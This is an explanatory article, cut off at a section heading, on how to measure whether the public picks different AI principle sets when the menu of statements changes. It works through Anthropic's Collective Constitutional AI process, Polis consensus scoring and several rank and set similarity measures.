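# Measuring the similarity of principle sets chosen by the public from different menus

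## What two runs of a public process give us to compare

An AI developer can ask members of the public to help write the rules for an AI system. In the usual design, people vote on a list of short statements (the menu), such as "The AI should tell the truth", and the organisers turn the statements with the most support into written principles. Together, these principles form a principle set, also known as a constitution.

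Someone has to write the first entries on the menu, and someone decides which later suggestions to let in. The same public might choose a different principle set from a different menu. Instability is a change in the outcome caused by changing the menu while the public stays the same. The obvious way to measure it is to run the process twice, with different menus, and compare the results. This requires a metric, a rule that gives a number for how alike two outcomes are. The same pair of runs can look nearly identical under one metric and quite different under another, partly because a public process produces several things along the way and each metric is based on only one of them.

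### From votes to principles in Collective Constitutional AI

In the best documented case, from 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public-input exercises on AI, asked a sample of Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Screening questions excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without that filter drew many junk responses.

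Participants voted on a modified version of Polis, an open-source web platform that shows one statement at a time and offers three responses: agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, a participant could also write new statements for others to vote on. The team wrote 21 seed statements, and participants submitted 1,127 more. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that no change of principles could satisfy (such as that the AI report illegal activity), and rewrote some clumsy entries. The remaining 275 statements were the menu. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 139 per statement. The typical participant voted on only a few dozen statements.

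The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that comes with the platform. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the recipe. The software records each person's votes as a row of numbers (+1 for agree, -1 for disagree, 0 for pass) and fills the gaps with each statement's average. Principal components analysis, a standard way to compress many columns of data into a few, then places everyone on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into between two and five opinion groups. For each group $g$ and statement $s$, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees:

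$$P(\text{agree} \mid g, s) = \frac{1 + \text{agree votes in } g}{2 + \text{all votes in } g}$$

The extra 1 and 2 put a statement with no votes at one half. Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Multiplying the groups' rates of agreement lowers the score of statements that divide them. The Polis report on the raw data from Anthropic's exercise showed two groups, of 708 and 386 people. If 80% of each group agree with a statement, its score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If 95% of the larger group agree but only 50% of the smaller one, overall agreement is almost the same, at 79%, but the score drops to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, describes the score as a deliberate guard against the tyranny of the majority,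 since one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring high.

The same page warns that the score can vary a lot with the choice of opinion groups. This matters when menus differ, because the groups are computed from the votes on the whole menu. If the organisers swap some statements for others, people can land in different groups, or the software can find three groups instead of two, and a statement's score can then change even though nobody has changed their mind about it. The number of groups alone affects the score. To reach 0.723, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each group if there are two equally favourable groups, and about 90% if there are three.

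In 2023 the cutoff score was 0.723. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70 and no natural cutoff. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written, then went down the public's ranking until they had 95 ideas from there too. They did this to keep model training comparable, and they mention other options, such as keeping every statement and weighting it by its score. Because the cutoff was just above the median, somewhat under half the menu was included, and many statements probably scored close to the cutoff on either side.

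Three people then independently merged by hand the statements that repeated an idea, and settled their disagreements by discussion. For example, they combined a statement against racist or sexist remarks, another against encouraging racism and a third against discrimination into a single principle. Finally, the team reworded everything as an instruction for comparing two responses, the form that Anthropic's training method uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This rewording slightly changes the meaning, because a rule that the AI should never do something becomes a preference for the response that does it least. The result was the list of 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

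In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic is open about the judgment this involved. The company could have kept the duplicates, which in some sense would have preserved majority opinion better, and it was not sure it had made the right trade-off. It also considered a template that would have quoted each public statement unchanged inside a standard instruction.

### Whether the seed statements mattered

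The organisers controlled the seed statements more directly than any other part of the menu. Seven of the 21 seeds were inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because there were eventually 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Anthropic gave the same argument and added that "we could have selected a different example set", but nobody reran the process with a different set.

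The argument covers who saw the seeds but not how the seeds influenced the statements people then wrote, so it is weaker than it first appears. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and made out-of-scope proposals. The team added seeds because examples drew out more useful submissions. So the seeds did shape the menu, but we don't know whether a different set of 21 would have changed it enough to change the 75 principles.

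Nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the final constitution, either nearly word for word (not endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty) or merged with similar statements from participants. None of the eight seeds that the team had tagged as potentially controversial appears there in its original wording, though one principle mentions conspiracy theories. The number of surviving seeds doesn't measure their influence, because moderators removed duplicates. If a participant had independently submitted a statement against torture, it would have been removed as a duplicate of the seed. Without the seed, the same idea might have got in under a participant's wording.

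Other Polis data give some reason to think that seeds are not interchangeable with statements from the public. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, for which organisers had typically prepared 23 seed statements in advance. Of these seeds, 70% won majority agreement, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote. Small and colleagues also note that early statements tend to collect more votes than late ones. Neither result shows what would happen to a constitution under other seeds. Finding out would require an experiment, and Huang and colleagues list sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices as future work.

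### Two small menus

In an invented example, two random samples of the same public vote on two menus, A and B, of eight statements each. The five statements with the most support on each menu go through. Support is the share of voters who agree, which is what group-aware consensus reduces to when there is one opinion group and many votes.

| Label | Statement: the AI should ... | Support on A | Support on B |
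|---|---|---|---|
| T | be truthful | .93 | .92 |
| H | discourage self-harm | .92 | .93 |
| V | protect privacy | .90 | .91 |
| M | remember past chats | .52 | .51 |
| J | use humor | .51 | .52 |
| E1 | admit mistakes | .91 | not on menu |
| E2 | acknowledge when it is wrong | not on menu | .90 |
| R | refuse to discuss illegal drugs | .58 | not on menu |
| N | not refuse to discuss illegal drugs | not on menu | .57 |
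| Q | end every reply with a question | .40 | not on menu |
| L | keep every answer under 100 words | not on menu | .40 |

The first five rows are shared statements, which appear on both menus in the same words. The public selects T, H, E1, V and R from menu A, and H, T, V, E2 and N from menu B.

A person reading the two results would say they agree on four points and contradict each other on the fifth. E1 and E2 express the same idea in different words. R and N share nearly all their words but require opposite things. Q and L are unrelated, but both lose, so they affect neither principle set.

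R and N can both win if some people would agree with either one. Their support adds up to 115%, so if both samples mirror the public, at least 15% of people would agree with whichever of the two they were shown. This is plausible given what is known about surveys. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns about acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement just because it is put to them. Framing can also lead careful voters to agree with either principle. Someone may want a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a drug and also want it to answer a worried parent's question about one, and each wording brings a different case to mind. Small and colleagues found something similar in a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, where opponents of the company tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi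 service could improve.

### Four things to compare

Each stage of the process leaves something behind that one can set beside its counterpart from another run.

The earliest result we can compare is the order of support, which is the full ranking with its scores. It contains the most information about the voters, including their views on the principles that were not chosen. T and H are the top two on both menus A and B, but in opposite order.

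The cut leaves the selected statements, still in the words that people voted on, but discards the margins. On menu A, R gets in with .58 while M stays out with .52, and after that R has the same standing as T, which has .93.

Editors produce the final text by merging and rewording what the public selected. This can hide a difference between runs or create one. An editor could easily turn E1 and E2 into the same principle, making the two runs agree on it exactly. Two teams of editors could also turn identical selections into texts that differ in length, grouping and emphasis. A reader who compares only the final texts can't tell the editors' contribution from the public's.

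The last thing to compare is behavior. A principle set has no effect until an executor applies it. An executor is a model or a rule that turns principles into decisions on particular cases. Anthropic trained a model on its 75 principles. In the small example, one could give each set of five principles to the same model, ask both versions the same questions and count how often the answers differ. R and N would make the answers differ, but only if some of the questions are about drugs.

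### Identical, partly shared and separate menus

Which of these comparisons are possible depends on how much the two menus have in common.

| | Identical menus | Partly shared menus | No statement in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of support | Yes, for every statement | Only for the shared statements | No |
| Selected statements | Yes, by exact wording | Yes, but some could not have won on the other menu | Only by judging meaning |
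| Final text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Identical menus are less common than one might expect. Two runs that start with the same 21 seed statements would still have different menus if participants could add statements, because the second group would write different ones. To keep the menus identical, the organisers have to freeze the list and close submissions.

An open process will therefore normally produce partly shared menus, which are awkward to compare. A and B have five statements in common, so a comparison of rankings covers T, H, V, M and J and leaves out the more interesting ones, E1, E2, R and N. Comparing the selected statements raises a different problem, because a plain list of winners doesn't show why a statement is missing. E1 is missing from B's winners because nobody in B had the chance to vote for it, whereas M is missing because it lost. A poll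 after the 2008 US presidential election, described by Pew Research Center, shows how much being on the list matters. When interviewers asked what one issue had mattered most and offered the economy among five options, 58% chose it. When people had to come up with an answer themselves, 35% named it.

People can respond differently to the same statement depending on the items around it. In an October 2003 poll, Pew Research Center found 37% support for legal agreements that would give gay and lesbian couples the rights of married couples, but 45% when the question came right after one about same-sex marriage. If neighbouring items can move an answer by eight points, then a statement T that appears on both menu A and menu B is not quite the same question on each. This is separate from the effect of opinion groups on T's score.

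When the menus have no statements in common, we can't compare the order of support, and the exact overlap between the winners is zero whatever the public thinks. We can then compare only meaning and behavior. Huang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they found that the public constitution and Anthropic's own overlap by roughly 50% in concepts, though no public vote produced Anthropic's.

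In all three situations, the two samples have to come from the same public in the same way. Pew Research Center does this in wording experiments by randomly assigning respondents to one of two versions, so a significant difference in the answers must come from the wording. Randomly assigning people to menus would likewise let us attribute a significant difference in their choices to the menu. A second run a year later, or with another recruitment company, would change the people as well as the menu, so we couldn't separate the two effects.

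### Similarity, distance and two baselines

Some metrics measure similarity, which rises as two outcomes become more alike. Others measure distance, which is zero for identical outcomes and grows as they become more different. The choice is mostly a convention, and subtraction can often convert one into the other. Neither number means much alone, because it is unclear what counts as high.

A chance baseline is the similarity one would expect if both outcomes had been picked at random from their menus. It can be large. For example, two random picks of five statements from the same list of eight must have at least two in common, because only three statements are outside the first pick. In a process that selects nearly half its menu, as Anthropic's did, two random selections from that menu would share nearly half their members on average. An overlap of that size would be no evidence that the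 public's views had influenced the selections.

The repeat-run baseline is the similarity between two runs with the same menu and method. It shows how much of a difference is noise. With 139 votes on a statement and true support of 92%, the typical sampling error is a little over two percentage points, so on samples of that size the swap between T and H in the example is not evidence of a real difference. Some of the noise does not come from sampling. Polis starts each calculation of the opinion groups from the previous result, so the groups depend on earlier calculations as well as on the votes. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes without that history, the number of groups matched the reported one in only 70 of 112 conversations. A proper repeat run therefore has to draw new voters and redo the whole procedure, including clustering and editing.

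Collective Constitutional AI has no baseline for how much two runs with the same menu would differ, since the team ran the full process only once. If a second run with new seeds produced a somewhat different constitution, the result would be hard to interpret, because only the part of the difference beyond that baseline could be attributed to the menu.

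## Comparing how statements rank by support

The standard way to compare the order of support in two runs is a rank correlation, which ranges from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Different rank correlations give quite different values for the small example, where the five shared statements rank T, H, V, M, J on menu A and H, T, V, J, M on menu B.

### Four measures on five statements

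Kendall's tau is a count of pairs. A pair of statements is concordant if both runs put its members in the same order, and discordant if the runs put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs and $n$ statements,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five statements make ten pairs. T and H swap places, as do M and J, and the other eight pairs keep their order, so τ is (8 - 2)/10 = 0.6. Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* that τ is easy to interpret because (1 - τ)/2 is the share of pairs in opposite orders, which is 20% here.

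Spearman's rho is based on how far each statement moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between statement $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four statements move by one place and V stays put, so rho is 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. Spearman's footrule adds the same moves without squaring them, which gives a distance of 4. Dasdan (2018), in *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity*, divides the footrule by its value for a complete reversal (12 for five items) and rescales it to run from -1 to 1. The result for A and B is 0.33.

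| Measure on the shared statements | A against B | Average for random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.8 | 0 |
| Footrule, rescaled | 0.33 | -0.33 |
| Ordinary correlation of support levels | 0.999 | 0 |

Footrule scores look low partly because random orders average below zero on that measure. Random orders average zero on tau, but with only five statements, chance can still produce a high score. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 (12%) would give a tau of 0.6 or more.

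The last row of the table differs from the others. No statement's support changed by more than one percentage point between the menus, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the support levels is almost perfect. Reporting only tau would make the result look moderately unstable, even though the support levels are nearly identical.

### Near-ties

The gap arises because ranks don't reflect the size of a lead. T leads H by one point on menu A and V leads M by 38 points, but tau counts each pair once.

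With about 139 votes per statement, as in Anthropic's exercise, support near 90% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is more than the gaps between T, H and V. If the support levels on menu A were the true ones and votes on different statements were independent, two runs of menu A with 139 votes per statement would disagree about the order of T and H 47% of the time, M and J 49%, H and V 40%, and T and V 30%. On average, 1.7 of the ten pairs would change order between the runs, and tau would be about 0.67. The tau of 0.6 between menus A and B is barely below this repeat-run baseline. T and H would each need about 5,500 votes for the gap between them to reach two standard errors.

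Scores in the real ranking were closer together than in the example. Half of the 275 statements had a group-aware consensus between the median of 0.70 and the maximum of 0.96, so adjacent scores in that half were about 0.002 apart on average. If 139 votes divide between the two opinion groups in proportion to their size, the standard error of a score near the 0.723 cutoff is about 0.05. This is much larger than the gaps between scores, so a second run with the same menu would have reordered much of the list.

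This kind of noise can be estimated statistically. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, propose estimators of the tau expected between an observed ranking and the true one. Repeating the runs is more direct. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) has a suitable design, with eight rankings of the same search systems, four made under each of two conditions. The average tau between rankings from different conditions was lower than the average within either condition. With menus, one would run A and B several times each and check whether tau between A and B is lower than tau between two runs of A or two runs of B.

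### Discounting reversals that don't matter

An obvious fix is to treat near-ties as ties. Tau-b is the version of tau for rankings with ties. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + X_A)(C + D + X_B)}}$$

where $X_A$ is the number of pairs tied only on menu A and $X_B$ the number tied only on menu B. If we round support to the nearest ten points, T, H and V tie at 90% on both menus and M and J tie at 50%. The six remaining pairs are all concordant, and tau-b is 1. If we round to the nearest five points instead, T is alone at 95% on menu A and H is alone at 95% on menu B. That leaves six concordant pairs, one discordant pair and one tie on each side, so tau-b is 5/8 = 0.625. The choice between two reasonable ways of rounding makes the difference between perfect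 agreement and hardly any improvement on 0.6.

Tau-b doesn't work if two statements are instead counted as tied whenever their difference in support isn't statistically significant. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) explains that tau-b requires ties to be transitive and that ties defined this way aren't. For example, with 139 votes each, 95% is not significantly different from 90%, nor 90% from 85%, but 95% is significantly different from 85%.

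Kutlu and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each pair separately. Their score is the average, over all pairs, of 1 minus a penalty. The penalty is 0 if the runs agree on both the order and whether the difference is significant, 2 if the order reverses and the difference is significant in both runs, and an adjustable β if the order reverses but the difference is significant in neither. For A and B, both reversals get a penalty of β, so the score is 1 - β/5. Setting β to 2 gives the original 0.6, and setting it to 0 gives 1. Someone has to decide how much an insignificant reversal should count, and I can't see a way to settle that from the data.

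Their measure also has a penalty, α, for pairs that keep their order when the difference is significant in only one run. Without this penalty, a run with 20 votes per statement could match the order of a much larger run by chance and give a tau of 1, although the small run could hardly distinguish any of the statements.

Gao and Oard, in *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient*, weight each reversal by the size of the gap and give more weight to the top of the list. They tested their coefficient by swapping pairs of search systems whose scores were not significantly different. It stayed at 0.97, compared with 0.92 for a measure with the same emphasis on the top but no allowance for gaps. On the small example, however, with menu A as the reference, it gives 0.50, lower than plain tau. The coefficient takes the share of the gaps above each rank that are in the right order, then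 averages those shares over the ranks. At second place there is only one gap, between T and H, and it is in the wrong order, so that rank scores zero no matter how small the gap is.

If we drop the emphasis on the top and weight each pair by its gap on menu A, the result is 0.98. Bhamidipati and Pal take a related approach in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, using a version of Kendall's distance that includes the spacing between scores. Weighting by gaps assumes that a ten-point difference in support matters twice as much as a five-point one. This seems fairly safe for shares of voters, but is less clear for group-aware consensus, which is calculated as a product.

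### Fixed cutoffs and why they fail

A cutoff for tau would make it easier to decide whether two runs are equivalent, and researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have tried to use one. They rank competing search systems by people's judgments of which documents are relevant, and they want to know whether other judges would have produced the same ranking. According to Ferro, many authors treat two rankings as equivalent when tau is at least 0.9 and as noticeably different when it is below 0.8. *ARES* (2023), a framework for testing AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, also counts a tau above 0.9 as a success.

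*Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) traces the 0.9 cutoff to a 2000 study by Ellen Voorhees, who found correlations from 0.841 to 0.996 in her data, averaging 0.938, and concluded that values above 0.9 were reliable. When the EIREX organisers made the same kind of comparison with 5,000 random pairs of judgment sets, the average was 0.926 or 0.927 for two of their performance measures but only 0.739 for another. The judges disagreed equally in each case, so whether they met a fixed cutoff would have depended on the performance measure.

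In *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) concluded that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than people had assumed. One problem they identified, which Ferro quotes, is that tau tends to be higher when the items have a wide range of scores. For example, in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), tau between human and automated rankings of 75 search systems was 0.89, but it fell to 0.84 when the 15 weakest systems were removed.

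The menu's author could change tau, deliberately or by accident, through the choice of shared statements. Suppose both menus also contained five statements that hardly anyone supports, with levels of support far enough apart that every run puts them in the same order. The same two reversals would then be among 45 pairs instead of 10, and tau would rise from 0.6 to 0.91, although the selected principles would be the same. If we removed M and J instead, only T, H and V would remain, and tau would be 0.33. With only five shared statements, tau can only change in steps of 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.9 would require perfect agreement.

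Ferro also found that removing weak systems changed the numbers but had little effect on the conclusions drawn from comparing a whole set of performance measures. This suggests using tau to compare several pairs of runs on the same list of statements, rather than judging a single value against a universal standard.

### Statements that appear on only one menu

Near-ties make a stable result look unstable. Making an unstable result look stable is a more serious fault for constitutions, and a correlation over shared statements can do this because it leaves out all the others. The public selected R, a refusal to discuss illegal drugs, from menu A and N, the opposite of R, from menu B. Tau would still be 0.6 if menu B had contained R instead of N, with the same support.

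Tau also doesn't depend on which statements the new ones displaced. On menu B, N took the last place in the principle set with 57% support. If N had been as unpopular as L, the public would have selected J, with 52%, and the AI would have had a principle about humor instead of one about drugs. Tau can be 1 even if new statements push every shared statement out of the principle set.

We could try to include the missing statements. Dasdan does this by adding the items missing from each list to its end, in the order they have on the other list. For the two menus this gives lists of 11 statements, with 20 of the 55 pairs in opposite orders and a tau of 0.27. The method was meant for search engines, where a result that isn't on the first page probably ranks further down. It makes much less sense for a menu. It places E1 ninth on menu B, below statements with 40% support, when E1 had 91% on the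 only menu where people could vote for it. (Rank-biased overlap, which compares lists from the top down, can also handle lists with different items.)

Some of those reversals involve statements that mean the same thing. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, have a way to allow for similarity, designed for search results that nearly duplicate each other. They give each pair of items a distance $D_{ij}$ and add up the distances of the pairs that change order:

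$$K_D = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{reversed}} D_{ij}$$

If every $D_{ij}$ is 1, the formula gives the number of discordant pairs, which is 20 for the 11-statement lists. Setting the distance between E1 and E2 to zero, because they are equivalent, only lowers the total to 19. Ten of the reversals involve E1 or E2, and nine of those are with other statements, such as E1 with V or E2 with R. The formula discounts two similar statements trading places, but here one replaced the other. Merging E1 and E2 into a single item before ranking would leave only one of the ten reversals, a near-tie with V.

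Kumar and Vassilvitskii assume that both rankings contain the same items and that the distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that two statements close to a third can't be far from each other. If the distances come from text embeddings, R and N could be close together because they share nearly all their words, and the measure would give little weight to their reversal, the one that matters most.

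### How a new menu can change group-aware consensus

So far, support has meant the share of voters who agree with a statement. If support is instead measured by group-aware consensus, a new menu can change how voters are grouped, which may also reverse the order of two statements that appear on both menus.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on T and V, and that 930 agree with T and 900 with V, whichever menu they see. On menu A, the other statements divide people into two groups over something unrelated, and each statement's objectors make up the same share of both groups. T scores 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.86 and V scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. On menu B, the other statements divide people into groups of 800 and 200, and all 70 of T's objectors are in the smaller group. T now scores 1.00 × 0.65 = 0.65. V's objectors still make up the same share of both groups, so V stays at 0.81 and moves ahead of T.

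This can happen because the map that Polis uses to form groups shows the directions in which votes vary most. Votes on a menu with ten statements about drugs contain more variation on that topic than votes on a menu with one, so Polis is more likely to group people by their views on drugs. The map is also based on incomplete data. In Anthropic's exercise, participants left more than 85% of possible votes blank, so most of the entries behind the map were averages. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) also warns that principal components analysis is not designed for binary data like these votes, and that some people can end up in a group whose centre is far from their own position. A modest change to the menu could probably move such people to another group.

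The number of groups can also change. When Gelauff recomputed the groups in past conversations, the number rose in 33 of them and fell in 9. Scores generally fall when there are more groups. If support for every statement were spread equally evenly across groups, the scores would keep their order as they fell, but many could still drop below a fixed cutoff.

To find out how much of a difference comes from regrouping, one can calculate tau once from plain agreement and once from group-aware consensus. If only the group-aware tau is well below its repeat-run baseline, regrouping is the likely cause. One can also keep the groups fixed, either by defining them before the vote or by forming them only from votes on the shared statements. The second method works only if there are enough shared statements to reveal real divisions, and five would probably be too few.

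### Weighting by position

A common complaint about tau is that a reversal at the bottom of a list counts as much as one at the top. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's remedy is to give each step between neighbouring positions a cost. Let $p(k)$ be the running total of the costs down to position $k$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions of statement $i$ on the two menus. A statement that moves has a weight equal to the average cost of the steps it crosses, and each reversal counts as the product of two weights:

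$$\bar p_i = \frac{p(a_i) - p(b_i)}{a_i - b_i}, \qquad K_\delta = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{reversed}} \bar p_i\, \bar p_j$$

Suppose the step from first to second place has weight 1/2, and the next three steps have weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. T and H swap places across the first step, which adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the total. M and J swap places across the last step, which adds 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256. The total is about 0.254, nearly all of it from T and H.

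There is good evidence for weights like these in search results. In Kumar and Vassilvitskii's data from Yahoo, the click-through rate was 49% for the top result, 15% for the next and under 3% for the tenth. In a process like Anthropic's, though, every statement above the cutoff becomes part of the constitution whatever its rank, so swapping T and H changes nothing in it. Swapping V and M would remove the AI's principle about privacy and add one about remembering past chats, yet it would add only 1/64, a sixteenth as much as the swap between T and H. Weights that favour the top would make sense if the developer also weighted principles by their support during training, an option that Huang and colleagues mention but did not use.

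The weighted footrule in the same work also has a technical flaw. Chen, Li and Feng (2012), in *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings*, give a three-item example in which a complete reversal has a distance of 17.5 and a milder reshuffle has 25, so one can't turn the footrule into a similarity score by treating the distance for a complete reversal as the maximum. Their alternative adds up the weights of the steps that each item crosses and is always largest for a complete reversal.

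Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, use position weights to measure how stable a ranking is when its criteria are weighted differently. They study rankings like those of universities, where someone chooses how much each criterion counts. An older measure, exact stability, is the share of possible weightings that reproduce a ranking exactly. Chen and Jagadish instead give each alternative ranking a credit of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the original, and average this credit over all weightings.

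Exact stability and position-weighted stability can give opposite impressions of the same ranking. For 30 universities, only ten of two million random weightings reproduced the original ranking, an exact stability of 0.000005. With position weights that halve at each step, the stability was 0.9933. The top five were the same in 69% of the samples, and at least four of them stayed in the top five in 98%. Across 420 rankings from seven datasets, the rank correlation between exact and position-weighted stability was only 0.25, so the choice of distance strongly affected which rankings counted as more stable.

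The halving weights keep the distance below 9/8 however badly a ranking is scrambled, so the credit never falls below about 0.32. A score like 0.9933 therefore needs careful interpretation.

Chen and Jagadish also propose a *priority distance*, which suits constitutions better. It is zero if a change in ranking leads to the same decisions, and otherwise depends on the most important decision that changed. If the only decision is which statements to select, swapping T and H or M and J leaves the distance at zero, but swapping V and M does not. This measure can be too strict when the selection is large. Among 500 universities, small changes to the weighting left exactly the same top 100 only 7% of the time, even though an average of 98 of the original 100 remained. For large selections, they suggest giving credit for the fraction that stays.

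All these calculations keep the list of items fixed and vary only the scoring. Applying the method to menus would require replacing the random weightings with random menus and using a distance that can handle statements that appear on only some menus. It would also take far more work, because a computer can try two million weightings on the same data, whereas each new menu needs people to vote on the statements they haven't yet seen.

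## Comparing selected statements when the menus differ

Comparing the selected statements as sets includes those that a rank correlation leaves out, such as R and N. The simplest rule counts two statements as the same only if their wording is identical. Under this rule, the public's selections from menu A (T, H, E1, V and R) and menu B (H, T, V, E2 and N) share three statements, T, H and V. E1 and E2 count as different, just as R and N do.

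### Jaccard, Dice and one-sided overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of statements two sets share, divided by the number of distinct statements in both together. The Dice coefficient divides the number of shared statements by the average size of the two sets. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets selected from the two menus,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

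The example has seven distinct winners, so Jaccard is 3/7 = 0.43 and Dice is 3/5 = 0.6. Since $J = D/(2-D)$, either number determines the other, and both always rank comparisons in the same order. But 0.6 sounds like a better result than 0.43, so a reader who doesn't know which coefficient the author chose could easily misjudge the similarity.

A third option is the share of one set that also appears in the other, $|A \cap B|/|A|$. When the sets are the same size, this equals Dice. If the organisers of run B had kept only the top three statements, H, T and V, all of B's set would appear in A's, but only 60% of A's set would appear in B's. Jaccard would be 0.6. Jaccard would also be 0.6 if both runs had kept four statements and shared three of them, but both one-sided shares would then be 75%. Because the one-sided shares distinguish these cases, they are worth reporting whenever the sets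 differ in size.

### Moving the cutoff

All these scores depend on how many statements the organisers keep.

| Statements kept from each menu | Shared | Jaccard | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The votes are the same in every row. Some of the swings in the score come from near-ties. T and H are one point apart, so the score jumps from 0 to 1 between the first two rows. M takes sixth place on menu A and J takes it on menu B, again by one point, and the score recovers once both are selected. The drop from four to five statements comes instead from R and N entering the selections.

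A cutoff after the fourth statement would be hard to dispute, because support falls by more than 30 points there on both menus. After the fifth, it falls by only five or six points. Anthropic's ranking had no natural gap, so its organisers could have justified a range of cutoffs, each with its own Jaccard index. Reporting the index across the whole range takes little extra work and makes it harder to pick a flattering one.

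Sampling noise at the cutoff also sets the repeat-run baseline. Under the same assumptions as for tau, R would keep fifth place in about 77% of runs, and M or J would usually take it in the others. Two runs of menu A would then have an average Jaccard index of about 0.87. The index between menus A and B is far lower, at 0.43, so the menu appears to have a clear effect. Under Kendall's tau, the same votes looked like noise, because the 0.6 between the menus was barely below the baseline of 0.67.

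### Rank-biased overlap

We can combine the scores at all cutoffs instead of choosing one. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists such as search results, which are incomplete and may have only some items in common. They argue, in a passage quoted in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures* (2014), that a measure "should not arbitrarily assign a cutoff depth".

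The calculation starts with the agreement at each depth $d$, which is the number of items the two top-$d$ lists share, divided by $d$. For menus A and B, the agreements at depths one to five are 0, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements, in which each depth has $p$ times the weight of the one before:

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$ is between 0 and 1. Yordanov (2024), in *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement*, describes it as the probability that someone reading down the two lists continues to the next rank. Such a reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ items on average, or ten if $p$ is 0.9 and two if $p$ is 0.5.

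The sum runs to infinity but the lists stop at some depth $k$. The usual solution is to assume that the last agreement continues for ever, which adds one term:

$$RBO_{EXT} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d + p^k A_k$$

With $p$ = 0.9, the five visible depths contribute 0.238 and the extrapolation contributes 0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.354, for a total of 0.59. With $p$ = 0.5, the contributions are 0.399 and 0.019, for a total of 0.42.

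Neither value is easy to defend for a principle set. At $p$ = 0.5, half the weight is on first place, so the score is low mainly because T and H, which are one point apart, swapped positions. At $p$ = 0.9, 59% of the weight is on depths below the fifth, where there are no principles. Yordanov warns that assuming constant agreement can distort the score most when the visible lists are short and $p$ is close to 1.

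Upper and lower bounds show how much the assumption matters. The lower bound is the score if the lists had no further items in common, and the upper bound is the score if they matched as much as possible. For the two top fives, the formulas in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) give bounds of 0.40 and 0.82 at $p$ = 0.9, and 0.41 and 0.43 at $p$ = 0.5. In a student project at Delft University of Technology, Kriebel defined a version of RBO for lists of known, finite length, which would suit menus better. It tends to give lower scores than ordinary RBO and to depend more on $p$.

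### How ties change rank-biased overlap

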